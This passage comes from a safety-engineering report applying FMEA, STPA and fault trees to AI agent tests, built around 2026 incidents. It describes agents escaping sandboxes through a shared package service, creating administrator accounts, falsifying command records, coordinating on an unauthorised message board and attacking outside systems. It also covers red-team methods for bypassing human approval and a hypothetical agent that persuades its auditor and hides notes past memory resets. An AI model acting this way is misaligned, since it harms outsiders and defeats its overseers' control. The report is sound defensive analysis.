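Next, the team lists each part's function, ideally as a verb and an object. The network rule should "block internet traffic", the package service should "supply approved packages", and the staff on call should "stop dangerous runs". The team then derives failure modes from these functions. The simplest is that the part does not perform its function (the rule does not block the traffic), but a part can also perform it too late, perform it only partly, or do something else as well.

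For each failure mode, the team then looks for causes in the level below and effects in the level above. Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level being analysed. For example, the engineer responsible for the sandbox would treat an open internet connection as a failure mode, which might have been caused by a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Someone analysing the developer's whole testing programme would treat the same connection as the cause of another failure mode, a test that harms outsiders.

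The team scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity runs from an effect that nobody notices (1) to one that endangers people without warning (10). Occurrence runs from a cause that cannot arise to one that arises all the time. Detection runs from a failure that existing checks will almost certainly catch to one that they almost certainly won't. This scale is easy to misread because a high score means that detection is poor. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000.

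The team normally deals with the failures with the highest numbers first, and gives each improvement an owner and a deadline. An improvement can make the cause rarer or the failure easier to catch. It seldom lowers the severity, because the effect is just as bad when the failure happens. Lowering the severity usually requires a different design. For example, if the developer replaced the live package service with an offline copy, an agent that took over the service would gain much less.

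Finally, the team scores the failure mode again once the improvement is in place. AIAG and VDA's *AIAG FMEA HB 2019 Errata* (2020), a list of corrections to the car industry's FMEA handbook, specifies that if nobody acts, the risk and its priority stay the same. The team keeps the finished form and revises it whenever the system changes or they learn something new from an accident.

### Designs and development processes

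Engineers distinguish an FMEA of a design from one of the process that produces or operates it. For the sandbox, an analyst would check the design for whether the package service could give an agent a route out, and the process for whether the engineer who sets up the sandbox might leave a connection open. The process can be poor even when the design is sound, as in Irregular's test environments.

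The process version can also be used for a trained model, which has no separate parts for an engineer to list. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues analyse the steps that produce a model instead of the model itself. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data, through collecting and cleaning it, training and tuning, to feedback from the model in use.

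Their template is a table in which each row already lists a step, a failure mode, a possible cause in the development process and a recommended practice. The developer adds the three scores, the RPN, further actions and the person responsible. Guide words help the team think of causes. For the step that prepares raw data for training, the failure mode is "insufficient data preprocessing", and the word "missing" prompts the team to consider that gaps in the data may have biased the model. The recommended practice is a standard cleaning procedure. The word "incorrect" prompts them to consider numbers put on the wrong scale, which can distort the relationships the model is supposed to learn.

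Some rows of the template are more persuasive than others. In one, data arrives so late that the seasons have changed, which matters for a vehicle that has to recognise a road under snow, and the suggested remedy is to state the required season and weather in the request. But under the guide words "too little", the suggested remedy for inadequate data preparation is to document every transformation, which would help somebody find the problem later but would not prevent it.

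A developer of agents would also have to add rows to the template. For the training step, Schmitt and colleagues list a model that fits its training data too closely or too loosely, a poor choice of algorithm, and badly set parameters. None of these covers what happened at OpenAI, where a model trained while agents were using an unauthorised message board. Schmitt and colleagues present the template as one part of a wider safety programme and leave demonstrating its benefits to future work.

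### A worked example

The table below shows a failure mode and effects analysis of the security test described above. The failure modes come from the 2026 incidents, but the scores are invented only to show the method.

| Function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Invented scores (severity, occurrence, detection) | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply approved packages | The shared package service gives a route out | An unknown flaw lets an agent choose what the service fetches | The agent attacks outside computers | 9, 4, 7 | 252 |
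| Give the agent a task it can finish | The task has no permitted solution | A file is missing or the target does not respond | The agent looks for forbidden ways to finish | 7, 7, 5 | 245 |
| Stop dangerous runs | Monitoring raises an alert but nobody stops the run | Staff on call think the alert is harmless | An attack continues and spreads | 8, 5, 6 | 240 |
| Block internet traffic | The network is left open | Two organisations misunderstand who should close it | The agent attacks outside computers | 9, 3, 8 | 216 |

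The open network gets a poor detection score because Anthropic took months to notice its own open network. Suppose the developer adds a program that tries to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before each run, and blocks the run if it gets an answer. The detection score falls from 8 to 2, and the RPN falls from 216 to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. The other two scores stay the same, because engineers will forget to close the connection as often as before, and an escape would be just as harmful.

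The check has to be automatic to get that score. Human inspection can never score better than 6 for detection, according to a guide to the car industry's handbook in Quality Digest (2020). If a person read the network settings before each run, the RPN would be at least 9 × 3 × 6 = 162. This rule comes from factories, but it suits AI testing because the person reading the settings may share the misunderstanding that left the network open.

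The failures in the other rows need different remedies. Anthropic's rule that testers confirm each task can be solved would deal with the impossible task, and OpenAI's rule on pausing after a severe alert would help with the ignored alert. None of these measures would do much about a flaw in the package service.

### What is wrong with multiplying ranks

The scores multiplied to produce an RPN are ranks, not measurements. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, conclude that multiplying such scores is mathematically invalid.

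In the worked example, the ranking depends partly on the arbitrary numbers used to label the scale. Suppose the team renamed its severity score of 9 as 20. The order of the severities would be unchanged, so the team would have expressed the same judgements. But the RPN of the open network would rise to 20 × 3 × 8 = 480, moving it from last place to second.

Multiplication also gives very different risks the same number. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 3 has an RPN of 60, as does one with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 3. The first might be an agent that hardly ever shuts down a hospital's computers, and the second an agent that wastes a minute on a failed download in almost every run. Shebl and colleagues point out that 24 different combinations of scores produce 60, and that the 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different RPNs. These are also spread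 unevenly, since the highest is 1,000 and the next is 900.

Small disagreements over scores can change the ranking. If the team raised the open network's occurrence score from 3 to 4, its RPN would become 288, the highest in the table. Real teams can disagree by much more. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital, staff scored 34 failure modes separately before they met. For half of the failure modes, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points. They then agreed on scores through discussion, but their agreement does not show that the scores are right.

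Occurrence and detection are also hard to separate. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) analysed checks on proton therapy for cancer in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, and noted that teams disagree about when an error counts as detected in time. The same question arises with AI agents. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruders quickly, but only after they had copied private data.

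Emert and colleagues accept these criticisms but still use the RPN more narrowly, to compare the same treatment process before and after a change, with the same scoring rules. They look for patterns across many failure modes instead of trusting single rankings. The comparison is even simpler for the check on the open network, because one score improved and the other two stayed the same. The team does not need to multiply the scores to conclude that the risk has fallen, but it cannot conclude that only a quarter of the risk remains.

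### The car industry's replacement

In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The team finds the priority by looking up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either act or record why the existing controls are good enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team doesn't have to do either. The standards body SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

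Barsalou illustrates the difference with two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The one with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 gets a high priority, while the one with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10 gets a low priority. The table does not always separate failures with the same RPN. Barsalou's two failures with an RPN of 60 both get a low priority, the first because it is rare and easy to detect, and the second because it does little harm.

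In the worked example, the table gives high priority to the package service, the impossible task and the open network, and medium priority to the ignored alert. The RPN had ranked the ignored alert above the open network. With the automatic check in place, the open network drops to low priority.

Barsalou also generated 10,000 random sets of scores. The table gave a high priority to 3,199 of them, but 249 of those had an RPN below 100. Some companies use that cut-off to decide whether to act, and they would have ignored those 249. The proportions would be different in a real analysis, where the scores are not random.

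The new method avoids false arithmetic, but a small change in one score can change the priority sharply. If the team raised the occurrence score of the open network from 3 to 4, the priority after the check would be high instead of low. The table is designed this way to favour prevention. Quality Digest describes a drill that sometimes made holes in the wrong place because workers had not positioned the metal part properly. An electrical check that cost about $25 stopped the drill from starting unless the part was in position, and the errors disappeared. The priority stayed high because workers still positioned the part wrongly as often as before. It would fall only if the factory added something like a clamp that pushed the part into place.

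The table also gives a low priority to any failure with an occurrence score of 1, even if it would kill somebody and nobody could detect it. This makes sense when a part's shape makes it impossible to fit backwards, but AI developers can rarely rule out a failure with that certainty. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before its agents escaped, and a team that gave escape an occurrence score of 1 on that evidence would have had no reason to do anything more.

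### Where failure modes come from

A scoring method can only rank the failures that somebody has listed. Shebl and colleagues tested how complete such lists are. Two teams of hospital staff analysed how their hospitals gave patients two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The staff overlooked missed doses despite knowing the work at first hand, so Shebl and colleagues advise teams to use sources of information besides their own experience.

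For AI agents, the best-known outside source is a catalogue by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the work behind the catalogue as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and future agents. The team identified five abilities that most agents have: acting on their own, observing their surroundings, changing them, remembering, and working with other agents. It then looked for ways each ability could go wrong by attacking existing agents, reviewing code and earlier security analyses, and reading research on designs that did not exist yet. According to Microsoft, the team also refined the list with other teams in the company and through interviews with outside developers.

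The catalogue contains 27 failure modes. Ten are specific to agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17, such as insufficient isolation and excessive permissions, also occur in simpler AI systems but matter more in agents. For each failure mode, the paper describes possible effects, the parts of a system where it is likely to occur and sample scenarios. These descriptions correspond to the listing and tracing steps of an FMEA. A general catalogue cannot include the scores, because the severity of a failure depends on what a particular agent can reach. Bryan and colleagues add that the list is not exhaustive and leaves out faults of the underlying model unless an agent makes them worse in some new way.

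In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven more.

| Added failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge does not check |
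| Visual attack | Something on the screen that people would overlook gives instructions to an agent that operates a computer |
| Session contamination | Material planted early in a long session biases later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself |
| Abuse of tool protocols | A malicious server exploits the standard that connects agents to tools, for example by overriding a trusted server |
| Disclosure of the system's design | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the conditions under which it asks for approval |

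Microsoft gives four reasons for the update. Free software for building agents had spread faster than security experts could handle; an audit of one popular package, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities soon after its launch in January. The Model Context Protocol had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products. The red team also had results from a year of attacks on working agents, which confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not expected.

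Its most important finding is that the failure mode the red team exploited most consistently was bypassing human approval, the safeguard in which an agent must ask a person before it does something risky. Some attacks sent people so many approval requests that they stopped reading them. Others exploited systems in which the agent did not always ask, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need a review. In several cases, an attack ran from start to finish with no human action beyond starting the agent.

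Microsoft does not publish success rates, and a red team looks for the weakest point, so the finding does not show how often approval fails in ordinary use. But it is a good reason to give human approval a poor detection score, much as the car industry does with human inspection. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules decide when the agent must ask for approval, and that the request describe the commands the agent is about to run instead of repeating the agent's own account of them.

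The incidents of 2026 offer a rough test of these catalogues. The 2025 list included insufficient isolation and gave "impact outside intended environment" as a possible effect. A developer who had worked through it would have had to think about escapes more than a year before they happened. The addition on trust between agents appeared a month before one of OpenAI's agents took another's "GO" as permission to continue an attack. But an engineer could not have learned from such general headings that the package service was the weak point, and no heading in either version covers a task with no permitted solution.

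Other catalogues can fill some of the gaps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sorts failures into four levels: technical components, operating loops, agent conduct, and networks of agents with their governance. The last level includes failures that an analyst would miss by looking at one agent at a time. In some experiments, agents exceeded their authority more often when tasks passed through longer chains of delegation, even though they completed more of the work.

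*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds severity ratings to its list, based on how far the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how independently the agent was acting and how easy the failure is to detect beforehand. The paper describes the ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements. A team that copied them into an ordinary FMEA would also count detection twice, once within the severity rating and once as a separate score.

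A language model can write a first draft of the list of failure modes. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that models speed up the writing and suggest failures a team had not considered. But the models score the same kind of failure inconsistently, so people still have to check the output.

### Ranking the failures of running agents

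Monitors produce many warnings once agents are running, and an analysis done before a test cannot deal with them. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used the severity part of FMEA to decide which warnings a person should read. They adapted four levels from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. People read the warnings at the top two levels, while software tracks or samples the rest.

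They tried this on an agent that checks company accounts, using 120 invented sets of documents. They planted one error in each of 100 sets and also ran the agent on clean versions of those sets, for 220 runs in all. The agent was unfinished and had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The system classed 243 as critical and sent them to people, and classed the other 10,210 as marginal, so people had 43 times fewer findings to read. But 220 of the 243 arose because the test set-up counted hidden files created by Mac computers as missing documents. Only the remaining 23 reflected the agent's own behaviour.

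The ranking also gave the agent's main defect too low a priority. One monitor produced 10,057 of the marginal findings, all because the agent was mistaking other documents for invoices. Each finding was minor by itself, so the system left them to automatic tracking, but together they revealed a fault that made much of the agent's work useless. Someone who read only the 243 findings would have missed this fault. Boston and colleagues noticed it because they examined the pattern across all the runs, and they regard the diagnosis as a main benefit of monitoring.

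The agent's defects also hid the planted errors, so the monitors produced the same patterns whether or not the documents contained an error. The experiment therefore could not show whether the ranking picks out an agent's real mistakes. The ranking used only severity, because a single artificial test could not supply realistic estimates of how often a failure would recur or how far it would spread. The study is good evidence that fixed severity rules can reduce how much people have to read, but it does little to show that people end up reading the right things.

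Severity levels are also useful in test results. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent research, argues that a success rate alone hides too much because it counts a harmless timeout and a catastrophic data leak as equal failures. It recommends also reporting the severity of failures, the variation in results and the worst case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) automates part of this by having a language model read each run's record and score the severity of every error from 0 to 10. This is practical for thousands of runs, but the scores may be as inconsistent as those in the review of FMEA tools.

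### Why AI is difficult for the method

FMEA was designed for machines with a parts list, such as a pump, where an engineer knows what every valve is for and has records of how valves fail. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no equivalent list for an AI model, because training sets its internal structure by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data. An analyst can list the functions that the model should perform, but cannot start from its components. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider it impractical to list every risk for systems built on language models. They still recommend FMEA as one of many methods that help without precise probabilities, and note that it is uncommon in AI.

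The parts that engineers can list also change often. A developer may replace the model, add a tool or open a new network route several times a year, and each change can make old scores wrong. People may not have time to revise the analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in children's and adolescents' hospital care, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time. An AI company that wanted a new analysis for every model would probably face the same problem, unless it started from the previous form and reviewed only what had changed.

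Occurrence scores are hard to set because an agent can behave differently each time it runs. An analyst who saw only the run in which Anthropic's model abandoned its attack, and not the later reruns, might have scored the failure as rare. Repeated runs give a better estimate, but only for the model and task tested.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent may work around the safeguards. Ordinary occurrence and detection scores assume that failures do not change in response to inspection. A bolt, for example, is no more likely to crack where inspectors cannot see it. But an agent trying to finish its task may try one method after another until it finds one that is not blocked, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands. The detection score for a check therefore depends on whether the agent knows about the check and can interfere with it. Gutfraind and Bier recommend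 treating the model as a possible adversary.

A team should therefore score each safeguard assuming that the agent is trying to get past it. It should give good detection scores only to checks that the agent cannot alter, and rescore everything when a more capable model arrives. The package service in the worked example might score 4 for occurrence with one model and 9 with its successor, even though the service is unchanged.

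The form also encourages a team to consider failures one at a time. Barsalou notes that an FMEA tends to miss failures that require several events together. The worked example lists the package service and the ignored alert in separate rows, without showing that each makes the other more dangerous, as they did at OpenAI. The form has no obvious place for a hazard in which every part works as its designer intended.

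## What does analysis of the whole system find that a list of components misses?

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent and had to shut them down on landing. Sensors on its legs detected the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software interpreted them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An engineer who checked each part separately would have found normal sensors and software that met its requirements.

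Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, and if no feedback loops connect the parts. These conditions roughly held for older electromechanical machines, but they often don't hold for systems full of software and people. Their alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. An STPA team examines how each command could lead to harm, rather than how each part could fail, as in FMEA.

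Poor feedback can cause problems even when the controller is competent. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The cause was the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but neither would have corrected the software.

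### The decision to stop a test

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four stages. The team defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, finds the unsafe control actions, and works out the loss scenarios that could lead to those actions. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) teaches these stages using the example of on-call engineers at a software company, who can undo a faulty release. OpenAI's responders faced a similar decision between 27 June and 7 July 2026, when agents in a security test had taken over the package service and the responders could have stopped the test.

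A loss is an outcome that the people responsible consider unacceptable. Here the losses might be damage to another organisation's computers, a worthless test result, and a long delay to research. Leaving out the delay would bias the analysis towards stopping every test. The main hazard is that agents keep running while they have an unauthorised route out of their sandbox, even if they have not yet harmed anybody. Another is that a useful test stands idle for no reason. The team inverts the main hazard to get a rule for the whole system that agents must not run while they have an unauthorised route out.

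The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and who receives what information. In its simplest form, the responders are the controller, the test is the process, "stop the evaluation" is the control action, and monitoring alerts are the feedback. A fuller diagram would add the managers above the responders, the package service the agents share, and other staff who see what agents do.

In the third stage, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table applies them to the order to stop.

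| How the action is unsafe | Example | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Responders let the test run while its agents control the package service | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| Given wrongly | Responders stop a harmless test, or destroy evidence while stopping a dangerous one | No known case; on 5 July, responders preserved the service's storage |
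| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Responders act only after the agents have had days to spread | Responders took the service offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert |
| Lasting the wrong time | Responders let tests restart while a route out remains | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July |

The last two rows treat taking the service offline as the stop, which may be too generous. OpenAI writes that tests "resumed" on 7 July, but not when they had stopped or whether anyone had ordered the stop. The tests may have stopped only because they couldn't run without the service.

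### From loss scenarios to design requirements

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen, or why a correct one might not work. Thomas and colleagues sort these scenarios into four classes. The controller may decide badly despite accurate feedback, the feedback may not show the problem, a correct command may not reach the process, or the command may reach it and have no effect.

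On 27 June the responders had accurate feedback, because they had traced the network scan to the test's own agents. OpenAI has not explained why they let the run continue. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July break-in mainly as a security issue. If the June responders had the same outlook, they may have been looking for a human intruder and relaxed when they traced the scan to one of their own tests.

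The decision to stop a test should depend on where an agent acts, not on whether the action seems normal for its task. If an agent acts outside its sandbox, responders should pause the test unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes close to this. The company is also working on software that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond.

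Responders may also understand the danger but feel unable to delay the work. Thomas and colleagues include a scenario in which a company's culture favours speed over undoing a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the escapes, and that the executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that models could be released on time. The report does not connect the warnings to the decision of 27 June, but the scenario is plausible enough to justify requiring that responders be able to stop a test without permission from anyone responsible for its schedule. OpenAI plans to define who may pause a test and who must approve restarting it.

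By 5 July, the feedback was incomplete because the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. On the diagram, this appears as a missing arrow from one group of staff to another. The requirement is that employees report unauthorised communication or internet access in the same place where responders record incidents, and that responders check those reports before allowing a restart.

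The early restart probably came from a mistaken belief that the repairs had closed every way out. OpenAI's log records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. These failures showed only that three particular requests did not get through, though anyone who saw them could reasonably have concluded that the repairs worked. About a day and a half later, agents found another way out. Tests should therefore resume only after people or models assigned to attack the rebuilt service have searched for other routes, and should begin with a few closely watched agents.

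A stop order can also miss some of its targets. This may have happened in late July, though there is no evidence of it between 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the attacking model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. Responders therefore need a control that stops every run of a given model or test, and a separate check that nothing is still running. OpenAI is developing tools to stop tests by type of workload, agent or task.

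Finally, the order could reach every agent and still leave the danger in place. On 26 June, agents created administrator accounts on the package service and downloaded a plugin to it that would let them run their own commands. If the responders had only stopped the test the next day, the accounts and the plugin would still have been there for the next run. "Stop the evaluation" should therefore also include cancelling the agents' credentials and restoring every shared service they could have changed, much as the responders did on 5 July.

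All of this is a reconstruction in hindsight. An analyst who knows about the message board will draw the package service as a way for agents to communicate, but an analyst in early June might have drawn it as a source of software and missed half of these scenarios. The reconstruction also depends heavily on OpenAI's own account, because METR and Redwood Research investigated only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents escaped in July through different flaws, which they might have found after any restart.

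### An analysis of an AI company's research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) was published before the incidents, so it avoids the problem of hindsight. It applies the method to an imaginary agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read and change secret code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. The scenario comes from a paper by Korbak and colleagues, who had sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for such an agent.

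Mylius listed 13 people, teams, programs and other parts of the system, including the agent's user and a human auditor, and treated the public internet as outside it. He named six losses for the company, such as stolen research and legal trouble, and concentrated on the first. He chose one hazard from a list of 18, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. He then examined the control actions in the four ways described above and developed loss scenarios for four unsafe ones.

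In one scenario, the safety team detects an attempt to steal data but delays the shutdown because the company is under pressure to finish important research. The team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. This is possible because the auditor can be persuaded and the agent can send the auditor persuasive text, so the analysis points to two separate remedies.

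The other two scenarios concern the agent's memory, which the system is supposed to erase between tasks. In one, a bug stops the reset from working, and nobody finds out because there is no check that the memory is gone. In the other, the reset works, but the agent keeps notes by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit. An analyst looking for broken parts would have a good chance of finding the bug, but would be less likely to think of the notes, because the reset and the file store both work as designed.

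Mylius's paper is dated September 2025, nearly ten months before OpenAI's staff let the test continue, and two of its four scenarios resemble what happened. Responders allowed a dangerous run to go on after a correct warning, although nobody has shown that commercial pressure was the reason. Agents also left notes in storage they were allowed to write to, though mostly for other agents rather than themselves. The resemblance is encouraging evidence that the method directs attention to the right kind of problem, but it is weak evidence of foresight because the scenarios are general and Mylius chose them as illustrations rather than predictions.

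The study has other limits, most of which Mylius acknowledges. It covers one threat and only the period when the agent is in use, and it draws on no inside information from a real company. Mylius found causes that the original safety case did not mention, but Korbak and colleagues had not tried to be exhaustive. He does not claim that only STPA could have found those causes. He recommends that a company assign one or two people to try the method on a single threat, record the resources it takes, and compare the results with those of its existing process.

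Mylius also looked at the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI explain how they manage serious risks. As of 2025, the frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may use methods that they do not publish, but outsiders could not tell from the frameworks how a company had searched for hazards or what kinds it was likely to have missed.

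### How STPA compares with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas write that many studies have compared STPA with older methods, including a version of FMEA. They report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases in which nothing had failed, and that it took less time and money. In some studies the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Those studies are better evidence than a reconstruction, because the analysts could not work backwards from the accident. However, Leveson and Thomas are leading advocates of STPA, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. They wrote in 2018, so the comparisons cannot have included agents like OpenAI's.

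There is less evidence about machine learning. Mylius cites case studies in which Rismani and colleagues (2024) used STPA on narrower AI systems and traced unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. These studies are evidence that the method works on such systems, but they don't show whether it finds more than an FMEA would.

The analysis of OpenAI's test gives some idea of the difference. The worked FMEA had already listed an alert that nobody acts on, so it covered the decision of 27 June. It did not cover the early restart, although a careful team might have found that too by asking whether the staff on call could stop a run only partly. The report that never reached the responders in July is harder to find with an FMEA, because no part on the list had the function of passing on such reports. The administrator accounts fall somewhere in between, because an FMEA team could list "service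 remains compromised" as a failure mode of the package service but would not necessarily connect it to the order to stop.

Google has reported the most encouraging results from industry. An article published by USENIX explains that its engineers often look for hazards by generalizing from past incidents, which is a poor way to find new kinds of accident. In a pilot that Mylius cites, two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Thomas and colleagues describe a later case in which 26 hours of engineers' work revealed seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved. They add that analyses several times identified flaws weeks before those flaws caused a major outage.

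Those outages are the most convincing evidence, because they happened after the analysis had pointed to their causes. The estimate of four prevented incidents relies on hindsight, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, is also an author of both reports. Neither report gives the number of flaws STPA missed. Google's services are a reasonable comparison for an AI company's infrastructure, where engineers also run shared software under time pressure, but Google's services do not try to get around their operators' controls.

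### Objections

The most common complaint about STPA is that it takes too long for companies that release new models every few months. Published times vary widely, from 26 hours for one design at Google to five months of part-time work in the pilot. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI, which took about an hour a week for four months, or roughly 50 hours in total. Its findings were accurate but "not exhaustive". A lighter version of the method may explain some of the time saved, since Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses adapting it to make it more practical. Even five months of part-time work would be a modest amount for a test whose failure could harm outsiders. That time is harder to justify if every new model or tool requires a fresh analysis, although Mylius expects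 that companies can reuse much of the diagram.

STPA's dependence on that diagram is a more serious weakness. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure, especially in a two-day workshop, because learners struggled to choose the right level of detail. A diagram that is too coarse shows OpenAI as a single controller and hides the gap between its teams. If it is too detailed, the analysts may run out of time before they reach the loss scenarios. The choice of boundary can also mislead an FMEA team, so STPA is no worse in this respect. One advantage of STPA is that drawing the arrows forces people to ask what feedback each controller gets. When Google introduced the method to new teams, this step frequently revealed missing or inadequate feedback.

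There is also little evidence that STPA prevents AI incidents. Mylius's system was imaginary, and Google's results concern ordinary software. A developer could test the method by having one team perform an STPA of a sandbox and another an FMEA, then attacking the sandbox and counting how many of the successful attacks each team had anticipated. Shebl and colleagues tested hospital FMEAs in a similar way by comparing them with incident reports. Until somebody runs such a test for AI agents, the case for STPA depends mainly on its record in other industries and on how well it fits accidents like OpenAI's.

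Even a successful analysis may produce more scenarios than a team can deal with. The control actions in Mylius's study are numbered up to at least 24, so asking four questions about each gives at least 96 answers. If each question turned up two unsafe actions, and each of those had three loss scenarios, the team would have at least 576 scenarios. Mylius suggests starting with those linked to the worst hazards. This accounts for severity but not likelihood, so a scenario that needs three rare mistakes would rank alongside an equally severe one that needs a single forgotten setting.

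Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support decisions about trade-offs. Mylius thinks expert judgement may be the best available guide, because there is little data on serious AI accidents and none on kinds that have never happened. He may be right about the data, but a developer with time to fix only ten of the 576 scenarios before the next test still needs at least a rough idea of which are most likely.

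## How likely is a failure, and how much do extra layers help?

In nuclear power and aviation, engineers estimate how likely an accident is by breaking it into smaller events, giving each one a probability and combining the probabilities. Telling whether the events are independent is much harder than multiplying the probabilities, and it matters because safeguards that tend to fail together protect far less than the same number of independent ones would.

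### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with AND where all of them must happen, and with OR where any one is enough.

Suppose the unwanted event is that an agent reaches an outside system during a series of tests. It can get out directly if somebody leaves the network open AND the automatic check before the tests misses the mistake. It can also get out through the package service if it takes over that service AND the outer network controls let the traffic through. Either route is enough, so OR joins them. The probabilities below are invented.

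| Route | What must fail | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Somebody leaves the network open, and the check misses it | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Package service | An agent takes over the service, and the outer controls let its traffic out | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

The analyst multiplies probabilities joined by an AND, and can add those joined by an OR when they are small. The total is about 0.006.

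Each row is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the unwanted event. Touzet and colleagues suggest using these sets to decide what to study and fix first. In this tree, closing the direct route completely would lower the total by 0.001, while halving the chance that an agent takes over the package service would lower it by 0.0025. A risk priority number cannot support that comparison because the scores used to calculate it are only ranks.

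An event tree works forwards from the escape to its possible outcomes. Suppose monitoring raises an alert in 80 per cent of escapes, and staff stop the run after 70 per cent of alerts. Staff therefore stop 56 per cent of escapes (0.8 × 0.7). Another 24 per cent continue despite an alert, as OpenAI's run did on 27 June, and 20 per cent continue without one, as Anthropic's did. The chance that an agent escapes and continues is 0.006 × 0.44, or about one in 380. Engineers sometimes draw both trees as a single "bow-tie", with the escape at the knot, causes on the left and consequences on the right.

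Each probability in an event tree has to be conditional on the events before it. Staff who stop the test in 70 per cent of drills may do so less often in a real escape, because a deadline that led engineers to skip the network check may also make staff reluctant to interrupt the test.

### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much its benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If ten layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, they are no better than one of them alone, and worse than a single layer that fails one time in a hundred.

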